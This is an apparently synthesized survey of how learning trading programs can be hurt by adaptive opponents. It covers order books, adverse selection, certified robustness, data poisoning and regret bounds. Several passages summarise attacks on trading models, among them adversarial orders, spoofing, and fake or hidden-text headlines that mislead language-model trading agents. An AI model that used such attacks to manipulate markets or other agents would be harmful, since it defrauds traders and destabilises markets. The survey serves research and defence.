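# Robustness against other learners in the same market

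## How trading programs learn from one another's orders

Many of the traders on a modern exchange are computer programs, and some of these programs learn, changing how they act in light of past results, prices or orders. Other traders supply most of what such a program learns from, profit when it draws the wrong lesson, and may be learning too. Researchers who study its robustness try to determine how badly such opponents can hurt it and what its designer can guarantee in advance. Much of the machine-learning work on robustness concerns attackers who tamper with a picture or a file before a program reads it. In a market, an opponent can influence the learner just by trading, without tampering with anything. It sends orders to the exchange, pays for those that execute, watches what the learner does and adapts.

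### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers with sellers (Gould, Porter and colleagues, *Limit Order Books*, 2010). The book is the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, with their prices and quantities. The example below takes its prices from the 2010 survey, with some quantities filled in for illustration.

| Price | Units that buyers want (bids) | Units that sellers offer (asks) |
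|---|---|---|
| $1.55 | | 4 |
| $1.54 | | 2 |
| $1.53 | | 3 |
| $1.50 | 2 | |
| $1.49 | 1 | |
| $1.48 | 2 | |

The highest bid is $1.50 and the lowest ask is $1.53. The 3-cent gap between them is the spread. The midpoint between them is $1.515, which traders and programs often use as "the price" when they need a single number.

Suppose a trader sends an order to buy 3 units at up to $1.55 while sellers are offering 3 units at $1.53. The order executes immediately, at $1.53 rather than $1.55 because trades take place at the price of the order that was already waiting. An order that executes on arrival is a market order. This one uses up the cheapest offers, so the lowest ask is now $1.54 and the midpoint is $1.52.

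Suppose the trader instead offers to buy 3 units at $1.51. Nobody is selling that low, so the order joins the book and waits, which makes it a limit order. If other buyers later offer the same price, most exchanges serve the earliest order first. The new order is the highest bid, so the midpoint again rises to $1.52.

Both orders moved the midpoint by the same half cent, which is called their price impact. The first cost $4.59 and left the trader owning 3 units. The second has cost nothing so far, and the trader can cancel it any time before someone sells to it. A trader can exploit this by spoofing, which means placing orders it intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand.

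Cancelling an order does not prove bad intent, though. *Continuous-time Modeling of Bid-Ask Spread and Price Dynamics in Limit Order Books* (2013) attributes the high cancellation rate on the Nasdaq exchange to "fleeting" orders, which traders place inside the spread and withdraw immediately if nobody takes them. According to Gould and colleagues, one ordinary reason for such orders is that many exchanges let traders hide part of an order, and programs send brief orders to find the hidden part. They also report that the quantities waiting at the best bid and ask help predict the next price change. This is a good reason for a price-forecasting program to read the whole book, including orders that may be cancelled.

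### Why a quote or a trade is evidence

A market maker is a trader that continuously quotes a price to buy and a price to sell and earns the difference. In the book above, a maker that buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 earns 3 cents a unit if the price doesn't change between the two trades. Its worst customers are those who know that the price will move. Someone who expects the asset to fall sells it to the maker, and the maker takes the loss if the price falls. Economists call this adverse selection.

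Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that adverse selection alone is enough to produce a spread, even if the market maker has no costs and competition has driven its profit to zero. In a simple example based on their model, an asset is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability. One trader in five knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth $110, the informed fifth buys and so does half of everyone else, so 60% of arriving orders are purchases. If it is worth $90, only 40% are. A purchase raises the probability of the high value from 50% to 60% and the expected value from $100 to $102, while a sale lowers the expected value to $98. To break even, the market maker has to ask $102 and bid $98, so that each quote already reflects what it would infer if a trader accepted it.

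After a customer buys, the maker starts the next round from a probability of 60%, and the same arithmetic gives a bid of $100 and an ask of about $103.85. It would have raised its quotes by the same amount if the buyer had known nothing, because it cannot tell informed customers from uninformed ones. Rational inference of this sort is right on average for the mix of traders that the maker assumes, but it does not protect the maker against a trader who buys in order to mislead it.

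Glosten and Milgrom also found that trading stops when informed traders are too numerous, or know too much compared with how badly the others want to trade. In that case, no pair of bid and ask prices lets the market maker break even.

This account depends on uninformed traders, but it is not clear why they would trade at all. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Whoever takes the other side of a trade may also have private information, and their willingness to bet is evidence that the bet is a bad one for the grain trader. The paper proves that private information by itself never gives risk-averse people a reason to trade if they have already shared out their risks as well as they can, they agree on how to interpret news, and it is common knowledge that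 everyone accepts the proposed trade.

Since people do trade, some of them must have another reason. Finance theory attributes this trading to noise traders, whose orders carry no information about what the asset is worth. Black (1986), in *Noise*, describes people who trade on noise as if it were information, or who just like trading. As a group they usually lose money, and their losses make it worthwhile for others to gather information. Other people may have more sensible reasons to trade. The CFA Institute Research Foundation (2015) lists investors who move money from the present to the future, firms that need foreign currency and hedgers who pay to be rid of a risk. It attributes professional traders' profits to these people's willingness to pay to use the market. It is less clear how much trading each group accounts for. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, conclude that the identity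 of noise traders is still a research question, and suggest that some are fund managers who trade needlessly to look informed.

Noise traders also hide informed traders. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an insider who knows the asset's value and sends orders alongside noise traders. The market makers see only the total, so the noise traders' orders provide what Kyle calls camouflage. If the noise traders double the quantities they trade, the insider's profit doubles, at the noise traders' expense.

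Black adds that even informed traders can never be sure that they are trading on information, and this applies to trading programs too. A program that has learned a pattern that arose by chance, or that someone planted, is itself a noise trader, and its owner may take a long time to find out because returns vary so much.

### What it means for a program to learn

A learning algorithm uses past experience to form a rule for what to do next. *Market Making without Regret* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version for a market maker, with all prices between 0 and 1. In each round, the maker posts a bid and an ask. A trader arrives with a private valuation of the asset, sells if the bid is at least that valuation, buys if the ask is below it, and otherwise leaves. The maker then sees the market price and closes its position there. If it bought at 0.40 and the market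 price is 0.45, it earns 0.05. The algorithm uses the record of all earlier rounds to choose the next bid and ask. It never sees a trader's valuation, only whether the trader bought, sold or left, so its quotes also determine what it can learn.

Reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms for problems in which an action affects later situations. The program observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts toward actions that led to more total reward, without needing to be told which actions were right.

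Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, trained competing market makers this way in a simulated market. At each of the 200 steps in a run, every maker chose one of ten distances from the midpoint for its bid and one of ten for its ask. Its reward was the margin on the units it traded, plus the change in value of its holdings, minus a penalty for large holdings. Only one maker received a private signal about a hidden condition that moved the price by making either buyers or sellers more numerous, but all quotes were public.

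The uninformed makers learned to use the quotes of their better-informed rival. Oberle and colleagues compared simpler rules with the policy these makers had learned when the rival's signal was perfect. A constant quote, tuned to conditions in which the rival knew little, earned 24.2 units less per run than the learned policy. (For scale, a single uninformed maker playing optimally against simple background quotes earned about 118.) Letting that quote widen defensively reduced the gap only to 18.2, while letting it follow the direction of the rival's quotes reduced it to 4.5. So most of the learned policy's advantage came from copying that direction.

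Following a rival is sensible as long as its orders reflect its information. A rival that notices it has followers could trade against its information for a while. In this simulation, the rival received a fresh signal at every step. Oberle and colleagues contrast this with an older model by Calcagno and Lovo, in which an informed dealer keeps its information until a public announcement and may deliberately mislead the others in the meantime.

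Trading agents built on large language models also learn by storing past episodes, reasoning about them in text and revising their decisions after seeing the outcome. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 studies published up to September 2026 and counted 80 that tested a system's trades in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or live trading. A backtest replays recorded prices, so even an agent that does well in one has not faced opponents who could respond to it.

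### What kind of game this is

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds and can base their actions on what happened before. When one player is a learner, each move an opponent makes earns or loses money now and also changes what the learner will do later. The opponent may therefore accept a loss now to influence the learner's later actions.

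A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero. A single trade is zero-sum if both sides know what the asset is worth. If its value is *v* and it changes hands at price *p*, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *v*, which sum to zero.

Trading in the market as a whole need not be a zero-sum game, for two reasons. The first is private values, meaning that traders can value the same contract differently. Suppose an airline would pay $110 for a contract that protects it against rising fuel prices, and the seller would accept $100. At a price of $105, each is better off by $5. The second is the presence of noise traders, who do not trade strategically. Leaving fees aside, the money still sums to zero over everybody, but analysts usually treat the noise traders' losses as a prize for which the remaining players compete. Two market makers can therefore both end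 the day in profit, and both may earn more if both keep their spreads wide. A game like this, in which the payoffs need not add up to zero, is called general-sum.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent that harms a learner most also earns the most, so it makes sense to make the learner robust to the worst case. The most harmful opponent in a general-sum game may also be harming itself, so a defense built against it may guard against something no profit-seeking trader would do.

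In *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, Onger and Foscari (2026) analyze a market in which several makers post quotes between 0 and 1. One trader, who knows the asset's true value, must buy if the value is above the midpoint and sell if it is below. The game is zero-sum between this trader and the makers as a group, but general-sum among the makers. For the game among the makers, Onger and Foscari look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

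At least one equilibrium provably exists under weak assumptions, and the market makers earn zero on average in it. If the value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, all makers bid 0.25 and ask 0.75. The trader buys whenever the value exceeds 0.5, and the average value is then 0.75, exactly what the makers charge. A maker that asks more sells nothing, because the others are cheaper, and one that asks less gets all the buyers but loses money on them.

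Trading programs that learn may not settle at an equilibrium. Oberle and colleagues cite work by Cont and Xiong in which market makers that learned independently settled at spreads above the competitive level.

Any market maker in Onger and Foscari's game can avoid losing money, whatever the others do, by bidding 0 and asking 1, the most cautious quotes possible, but it will not earn any money that way. To earn money, it has to risk a loss by quoting closer to the asset's value, which it estimates from other traders' orders. What guarantee can a learner have if it takes this risk while its opponents are also learning?

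## Guarantees against fixed perturbations, and what a trading opponent changes

The most studied robustness guarantee comes from image recognition. It ensures that an attacker who changes an input slightly, within a set limit, cannot change the program's output.

### The guarantee and how to prove it

A classifier is a program F that takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo, and outputs a label. F is robust at x within a distance ε if it gives the same label to every input within that distance of x, which *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) writes as F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε. The distance is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

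Researchers became interested in this condition in the early 2010s, when they found that tiny, deliberate changes to an input could make a neural network mislabel it. They call these altered inputs adversarial examples. An attacker who knows the network can find them by calculating which changes would increase its error fastest and making those changes in small steps. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade in which each defense stopped particular attacks until someone found a new one that worked. Certified defenses are meant to end this cycle by proving that no successful attack exists within the distance ε.

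One way to guarantee robustness against fixed perturbations is to limit how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose a network computes a score and chooses between two labels by the score's sign. If the score is now 0.6 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the label can't change when the input moves less than 0.3.

Another method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and outputs the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most frequent labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the guaranteed distance is (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)], where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is about 0.64. The formula needs only these probabilities from the classifier, so the method works with any classifier, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*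 (2026) points out. In practice, the program estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Certification works today, but only for small changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, Hu and colleagues' best network labels 92.7% of photos correctly. For 81.7%, the label is correct and provably stays the same when the photo is changed by a distance of up to 36/255. Changing one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps would use up that distance. At three times the distance, the share falls to 55.8%. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, the network labels 57.0% correctly, and 41.2% are certified at the smaller distance.

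A certificate also doesn't show that a label is right. Cullen and colleagues note that an input someone has already tampered with can have a certificate, and that a program that always gives the same answer has one for every input.

### Attacks on trading models

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2021), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For each stock they trained a linear classifier, a plain neural network and an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. Each model took in one minute of data, reduced to the average price in the book weighted by quantity, and predicted whether this average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, slightly better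 than the 33% expected from guessing, though even profitable forecasters typically beat such baselines by only a few points.

The simulated attacker could only add orders, in whole shares, at the ten best prices on each side of the book, and executing them all could require no more than $100,000. On Ford, these orders cut the plain network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. They required about $24,000 of capital on average and added 0.4% to the quantity on the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. Nvidia was harder to attack, and the same type of network lost 8 points there. Its shares cost about $180, against $9 for Ford, and traded less, so the attacker could move the average only in coarse steps.

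That attacker knew the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data in advance. For a more realistic test, Goldblum and colleagues also used past data to compute a fixed sequence of orders meant to produce one particular prediction, then applied it unchanged to later data. They counted how often it succeeded on inputs for which the model had correctly predicted something else. A sequence computed from the plain network for Ford succeeded on 36% of those inputs against that network, and on 40% against the LSTM, which the attacker had not used to compute it.

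Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021), in *Taking Over the Stock Market*, attacked models that predict whether a stock will rise or fall over the next five minutes. They trained three networks of different designs on minute-by-minute data for S&P 500 companies from late 2017. On data from early 2018, all three were right about two-thirds of the time. For each stock and network, they computed a small pattern of changes, about 0.02% of the stock's price, that an attacker could add to any later data. They tested the patterns on five stocks, with equal numbers of rises and falls. With the patterns added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size made a difference of at most 2 percentage points.

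For IBM and Apple, a pattern computed for one network worked about as well on the other two, although all three shared the code that prepared their inputs. The effect faded over the six weeks of test data and was weakest in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply.

This attacker alters the victim's data without trading, either by intercepting it on the way from the broker or by being the broker. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that traders compare the feeds of several brokers, which costs money but would expose the changes. This comparison would not expose the attacker that Goldblum and colleagues simulated, because that attacker's orders are really in the order book and appear in every feed.

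Later work has found similar weaknesses in other systems. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, trained a forecaster on ten years of daily prices for 360 stocks and doubled the slope of its forecasts by making small changes to its inputs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports an attack on agents that use language models to trade on news. Putting look-alike letters and hidden text into one day's headlines lowered annual returns by 3.7 percentage points on average and by up to 17.7.

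A certificate could rule out some of these attacks if it covered changes of the right kind and size. But it depends on five assumptions: the model is fixed, the possible changes are known and bounded, making them is free, nothing else in the input changes, and the attacker wants an error rather than a profit. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize most research on adversarial attacks for leaving out what matters in finance, including inputs that arrive through the market, attackers' costs and continuous retraining.

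### Is the model fixed?

A certificate applies to one version of a model, but a learner in a market keeps updating on recent data, including prices and orders that the attacker influenced. Suppose a market maker retrains every night, and a certificate guarantees that nobody can shift its estimate of an asset's value by more than 1 cent during the day. An attacker shifts the estimate by 1 cent in the same direction every day, and each night's retraining starts from the shifted estimate. After 20 days the estimate is off by 20 cents, even though the guarantee held every day.

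Attacks on training data are called data poisoning. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who alters training examples one at a time as they arrive, without knowing what will come next, and describes near-optimal attacks. In the experiments of *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), attackers who took account of the learner's step-by-step updates did much better than those who ignored them.

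Retraining may also make the attacker's task harder, because the target keeps changing. A certificate can hold against an adaptive adversary, an opponent whose moves may depend on what the learner has done so far, if the learner has stopped changing. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for programs that act repeatedly, such as one that plays Pong. The usual proof for smoothing fails here because the attacker's later changes can depend on noise the program added earlier. Their proof guarantees a minimum expected total reward even if some individual actions change.

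### Are the possible changes known and bounded?

Kumar and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the attacker has a fixed budget for the whole game. With a budget of 1, for example, the attacker can make one change of size 1 or a hundred changes of size 0.1. A trader also has limited capital, but the profit from one attack can fund the next, so its budget can grow.

It is also unclear how to measure distance. One order that stays in the book can slightly alter every later number the victim reads. The models of Goldblum and colleagues took in 6,000 numbers per minute. If all 6,000 change by the same amount, a Euclidean certificate of radius r covers the change only if that amount is at most about r/77, because 77 is roughly the square root of 6,000.

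Language models can react to changes that have no numerical size. In *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026), language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Some attacks only rewrote a rival's price of "1.47" as "147 cents" or listed the firms in a different order. The most effective attacks added a vague comment, such as a claim that demand was weakening, although demand had not changed and the model had the figures that determined it. For one model, this comment lowered the firms' average profit from −0.15 to −3.84, on a scale where 0 is the normal competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

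Deleting the comments stopped this attack, but a real trader may need to read the news. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested fabricated news on a trading agent, and the attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average. They worked because the fabricated news had the same marks of credibility as real news, so no filter based only on content can separate the two.

### Is it free to make changes?

A certificate assumes that an attacker can make any change within distance ε at no cost and can't make any change beyond it. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes considering what a change costs the attacker and what it brings in instead. In the paper's example, a fraudster wants to get a payment past a detector. It makes little sense to call switching from an Android phone to an iPhone a "small" or "large" change,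 but the switch has a price, and the fraudster will pay it more readily to get a $2,000 payment through than a $200 one.

The main risk of placing a misleading order is that someone may accept it. The attacker then owns something it didn't want, possibly bought from someone who knew that the price was about to fall. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, describe how manipulators choose a distance from the best price that gives a large price impact with a low risk of execution. They estimate that 31% of the large orders in a sample from a cryptocurrency exchange could have spoofed the market, whatever their owners intended. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) concludes that spoofing has little downside if execution is unlikely enough.

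Goldblum and colleagues found an average cost of less than $1 per attack, before fees. The cost was low partly because few orders executed within the minute, and partly because gains and losses on those that did roughly cancelled out. So the attacker mostly needed capital and a tolerance for risk. The true cost could be higher, since their simulation is a backtest, in which no other traders could take advantage of the attacker's orders.

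### Does everything else stay put?

In the definition, x′ differs from x only by what the attacker changed. In a market, other traders respond to the change, and the learner then receives their responses as input. The learner's own trades also affect its input. If an attacker fools it into buying, its purchases push up the price, which seems to confirm its forecast.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a fake headline about a stock they held, and all three sold their whole position. They then simulated a market of 400 agents that decided in the same way. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run, because the agents all sold at almost the same time. The attacker had changed one line of text, but the agents then had to deal with a real fall in price, which no limit on changes to the text would describe. Automatic trading halts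 and strict loss limits, both outside the language model, prevented the crashes.

Other traders' reactions can also dampen an attack. When an order pushes a price away from the asset's value, informed traders can profit by trading in the other direction. Their trades move the price back and may leave the attacker with a loss.

### Does the attacker want an error?

Many attacks only maximize the victim's error, which Luszczynski considers insufficient because it gives the attacker no clear advantage. Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, let such an attacker trade in a simulated order book with 40 investors and a market maker that adjusted its quotes to the balance of buy and sell orders. The attacker reduced the maker's median profit to 92% of normal. An agent that placed random orders reduced it to 95%, so most of the harm did not depend on choosing orders cleverly. The attacker lost about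 50,000 on average in the simulation's currency, and the benefit went partly to the investors, whose average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000.

A guarantee against every possible error covers unprofitable attacks like this one, but it misses some profitable ones, because an opponent can make money from a learner whose output never changes. In the earlier example based on Glosten and Milgrom's model, a market maker that keeps asking $102 after a customer buys loses an average of about $1.85 on the next purchase. Its quotes would be perfectly robust under the definition, and informed traders would profit from them. An attacker's changes to a photo carry no information about what it shows, but an order may come from someone who knows what the asset is worth, so a good trading program has to respond to it.

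### Cost against adaptation

An attacker's need to make a profit can protect a learner better than any certified distance. Suppose that shifting the learner's estimate by 1 cent costs the attacker $500 in expected losses. The attacker must then trade more than 50,000 shares against the error to profit. A learner that trades at most 10,000 shares a day would lose at most $100 a day to this error, so a one-day attack isn't worthwhile. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs for this argument, as Kireev and colleagues point out.

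However, if the error persists when the learner retrains, the attacker can collect $100 a day and is in profit after the fifth day. If ten other learners use a similar model and make the same mistake, the attacker may be in profit on the first day. The learner therefore has to limit its losses over the whole sequence of trades, while it keeps learning and its opponents adapt. Regret bounds apply to the whole sequence and do not require an ε. They limit how far a learner's total earnings can fall below what some alternative would have earned.

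## Regret and policy regret: comparing a learner with what it could have earned

Suppose a market maker has ten possible spreads and uses one of them in each of T rounds. Let aₜ be the spread it chooses in round t, and let uₜ(a) be what spread a would have earned in that round. External regret is how much better the best single fixed action would have done against the opponent's moves as they actually occurred:

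R(T) = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

If the maker earned $900 in a day, and the best fixed spread would have earned $1,000 from the same customers at the same prices, its external regret is $100. Researchers say a learner has "no regret" if its total regret R(T) grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. The total may keep growing, but the average per round shrinks toward zero.

### Hedge

A simple algorithm called Hedge, or multiplicative weights, has no regret in this sense. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) traces it to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. It works as follows:

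1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Draw an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe what every action would have earned, and multiply each action's weight by e^(ηu), where u is that amount and η is a fixed learning rate.
4. Return to step 2.

In this example, a maker chooses between a narrow and a wide spread, with η = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1. It starts with a 50% chance of choosing each.

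| Round | Narrow earns | Wide earns | New weight of narrow | New weight of wide | Chance of narrow in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 48% |

Over the three rounds, the maker earns 1.20 on average. The wide spread would have earned 1.4, so the expected regret is 0.20.

To bound the regret, one can track the sum of the weights, as *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) does. With K actions, the sum starts at K. If the learner's expected reward in a round is g, the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8) in that round. After T rounds it is at most K·e^(ηG + η²T/8), where G is the learner's expected total. But the sum is also at least the weight of the best action, which is e^(ηG*) if that action would have earned G* in total. Taking logarithms gives

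G* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / T), which gives a regret of at most √(T ln K / 2). For ten actions and a million rounds, this is about 1,073, or 0.001 per round. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, constructed opponents that force this much regret on Hedge, so a better analysis cannot lower the bound. Varying the learning rate over time could lower the bound by at most a third.

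The opponent's motives don't matter because the proof assumes only that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the opponent can't predict the random draw. The rewards may come from noise traders, an informed trader or someone who knows the learner's weights and wants to ruin it. With two actions, an opponent that could predict the draw might make the chosen action earn 0 and the other earn 1 in each of the T rounds. The learner would then earn nothing, while the better fixed action would earn at least T/2.

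Hedge also needs the rewards that the other actions would have earned, which a market maker often doesn't know. Researchers use the term bandit feedback for cases where a learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The EXP3 algorithm handles these cases by running Hedge on estimated rewards. Its regret is at most √(7TK ln K), or about 12,700 in the same example.

### An opponent that reacts

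An oblivious adversary is an opponent whose moves are all fixed in advance. Against such an opponent, regret is how much more the learner would have earned by always playing the best single action. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that this is no longer true if the opponent adapts, because the formula replaces the learner's actions but keeps the opponent's reactions to the original ones.

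Suppose that two market makers each quote a narrow or a wide spread, and that the learner earns the following amounts per round, in cents:

| | Rival quotes wide | Rival quotes narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Learner quotes wide | 3 | 0 |
| Learner quotes narrow | 4 | 1 |

The rival starts with a wide spread and then copies whatever the learner did in the previous round. Whichever spread the rival quotes, the learner earns 1 cent more by quoting narrow than by quoting wide, so Hedge soon quotes narrow almost all the time. A learner that always quotes narrow earns 4 cents in the first round and 1 cent in every later round. Its external regret is zero, because a wide quote would have earned less in each round against the rival's actual quotes. But if the learner had always quoted wide, the rival would have too, and the learner would have earned 3 cents per round at its customers' expense.

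Policy regret is how much better a fixed action would have done, counting how the opponent would have responded to it. The reward in round t now depends on all the learner's actions so far:

P(T) = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

For the learner that always quotes narrow, this is about 2 cents per round, or $20,000 over a million rounds.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a learner sometimes has to choose between low policy regret and low external regret. A learner facing the copying rival has to make this choice. If it always quotes wide, it has essentially no policy regret, but its external regret is 1 cent per round, because quoting narrow would have earned 4 cents against a wide rival.

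The 2018 paper also shows that this conflict disappears if both players use algorithms such as Hedge, which change their behavior slowly. With ten actions and a million rounds, changing what Hedge observed in ten rounds changes any weight by about 4% at most, so a rival that uses Hedge hardly reacts to the learner's latest moves. However, the benchmark in this result replaces only the learner's last m actions, so it doesn't count what the learner could have gained by steering the rival differently from the start.

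### An opponent that never forgives

Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive adversary. For any learner, let y be the action it is most likely to choose first. With ten actions, the learner chooses y first with probability at least 10%. If it does, the opponent makes every action earn 0 in all later rounds. Otherwise, the opponent makes every action earn 1 in those rounds.

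The learner falls into this trap with probability p and then loses T − 1 compared with any other fixed action. Its policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which is about 100,000 for ten actions and a million rounds. Learning can't help, because the learner can't undo its first move. Its external regret is zero, since all actions earn the same in any given round.

A profit-seeking trader would probably not punish one quote forever, and on an anonymous exchange it might not know whose quote it was. But an opponent can also cause large policy regret by exploiting a particular algorithm. The 2012 paper describes an opponent that simulates EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability the simulation currently gives it. EXP3 then spreads its choices evenly and, with ten actions, loses about 0.1 per round. A learner that always chose the same action would lose almost nothing per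 round, because the simulated EXP3 would move away from that action and its loss would fall.

### Opponents with a short memory

A learner can achieve low policy regret if the opponent reacts only to the learner's current action and previous m actions. In the 2012 paper, the learner does this by changing actions less often. It divides the rounds into batches of length τ, with τ greater than m. EXP3 chooses an action at the start of each batch, the learner repeats it throughout the batch, and EXP3 then receives the average reward as if the batch had been a single round.

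After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current action and reacts as if the learner had always used it. Most of the batch therefore shows what the action would earn as a permanent policy. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, scaled up because each of its choices now lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m rounds at the start of each batch when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action, and the third covers an incomplete last batch. Long batches reduce the second term but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. With the best balance, the bound grows like T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. The constants matter too, as these bounds for ten actions and a million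 rounds show:

| Algorithm and type of regret | Batch length | Bound | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, external regret | – | 1,073 | 0.001 |
| EXP3, external regret | – | 12,700 | 0.013 |
| Batched EXP3, policy regret, memory of 1 round | 18 | 109,000 | 0.11 |
| Batched EXP3, policy regret, memory of 10 rounds | 135 | 222,000 | 0.22 |

Arora and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could beat T^(2/3). Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that when losses may drift over time, an opponent with bounded memory can force regret of about this order even if the learner sees every action's reward. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved a similar limit for a learner that sees only its own rewards and pays a fee whenever it changes its action, which amounts to facing an opponent that remembers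 one round. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) sharpens the rate to (T/log T)^(2/3).

### Learning how the opponent reacts

A learner can do better by modeling the opponent's reactions. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) proves that policy regret can grow like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, in a more complicated setting. The players play a series of episodes, each with several steps. Both influence a hidden state, such as the true demand for an asset, and see only partial signals of it. The opponent's strategy in each episode is a fixed function of the learner's last m strategies.

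The learner repeats four steps:

1. It finds the models of the world and of the opponent's reactions that fit the data well.
2. It chooses the strategy with the highest expected reward under the most favorable of these models.
3. It plays this strategy for m − 1 episodes and discards the data, so that the opponent can adjust.
4. It keeps playing the strategy and collecting data for up to 2 episodes the first time, 4 the next, then 8 and so on, but stops early if the data contradict the model.

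The learner must stop early, because otherwise an optimistic but wrong model can determine its behavior for most of the game. Arora gives an example in which the regret is then at least T/4. The method also works if the opponent's memory fades gradually. If the weight on past strategies shrinks by 10% per episode and T is a million, the learner has to give the opponent about 146 episodes to adjust.

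The √T rate depends on strong assumptions. The learner must start with a family of models that includes the truth, and its observations must reveal enough about the hidden state. The opponent's reactions must also change smoothly with the learner's strategy, which rules out a rival that abruptly leaves the market when the learner's probability of quoting a narrow spread passes 50%. Arora cites a counterexample by Sang and Nguyen-Tang showing that low policy regret can be impossible without this condition. Even with a known model, finding the best strategy may take far too much computation. Most importantly for trading, the opponent's rule for reacting must stay the same, but a rival that learns may change its rule as it gains experience.

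The benchmark could also be more demanding. The 2012 definition compares the learner only with fixed actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes comparing the learner with strategies that respond to the history of play, as long as they respond similarly to similar histories.

### Regret bounds for market makers

Since 2024, several papers have proved regret bounds for the market-making model of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in which prices lie between 0 and 1 and the maker closes each position at the market price at the end of the round. If the maker bids B and asks A, the trader's valuation is V and the market price is M, the maker's profit is

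u = (M − B)·1{V ≤ B} + (A − M)·1{V > A},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the profit from buying and the second the profit from selling.

The model also assumes that each trader trades one unit and that the maker can close its position without paying a fee or moving the price. The maker therefore never carries inventory, which is the main risk in some other models. The 2024 paper notes that the prices can also be distances from a reference price announced each round. The benchmark is then a maker that always quotes at the same distance from the reference, which makes more sense over a long period than one that never changes its prices.

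The possible guarantees depend on what the maker sees and what an adversary controls. The table shows how regret grows with T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Source | When the maker sees V | Market prices | Valuations | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) | Never | Random | Random, independent of prices | T^(2/3) |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) | Never | Random | Random, may depend on prices | T |
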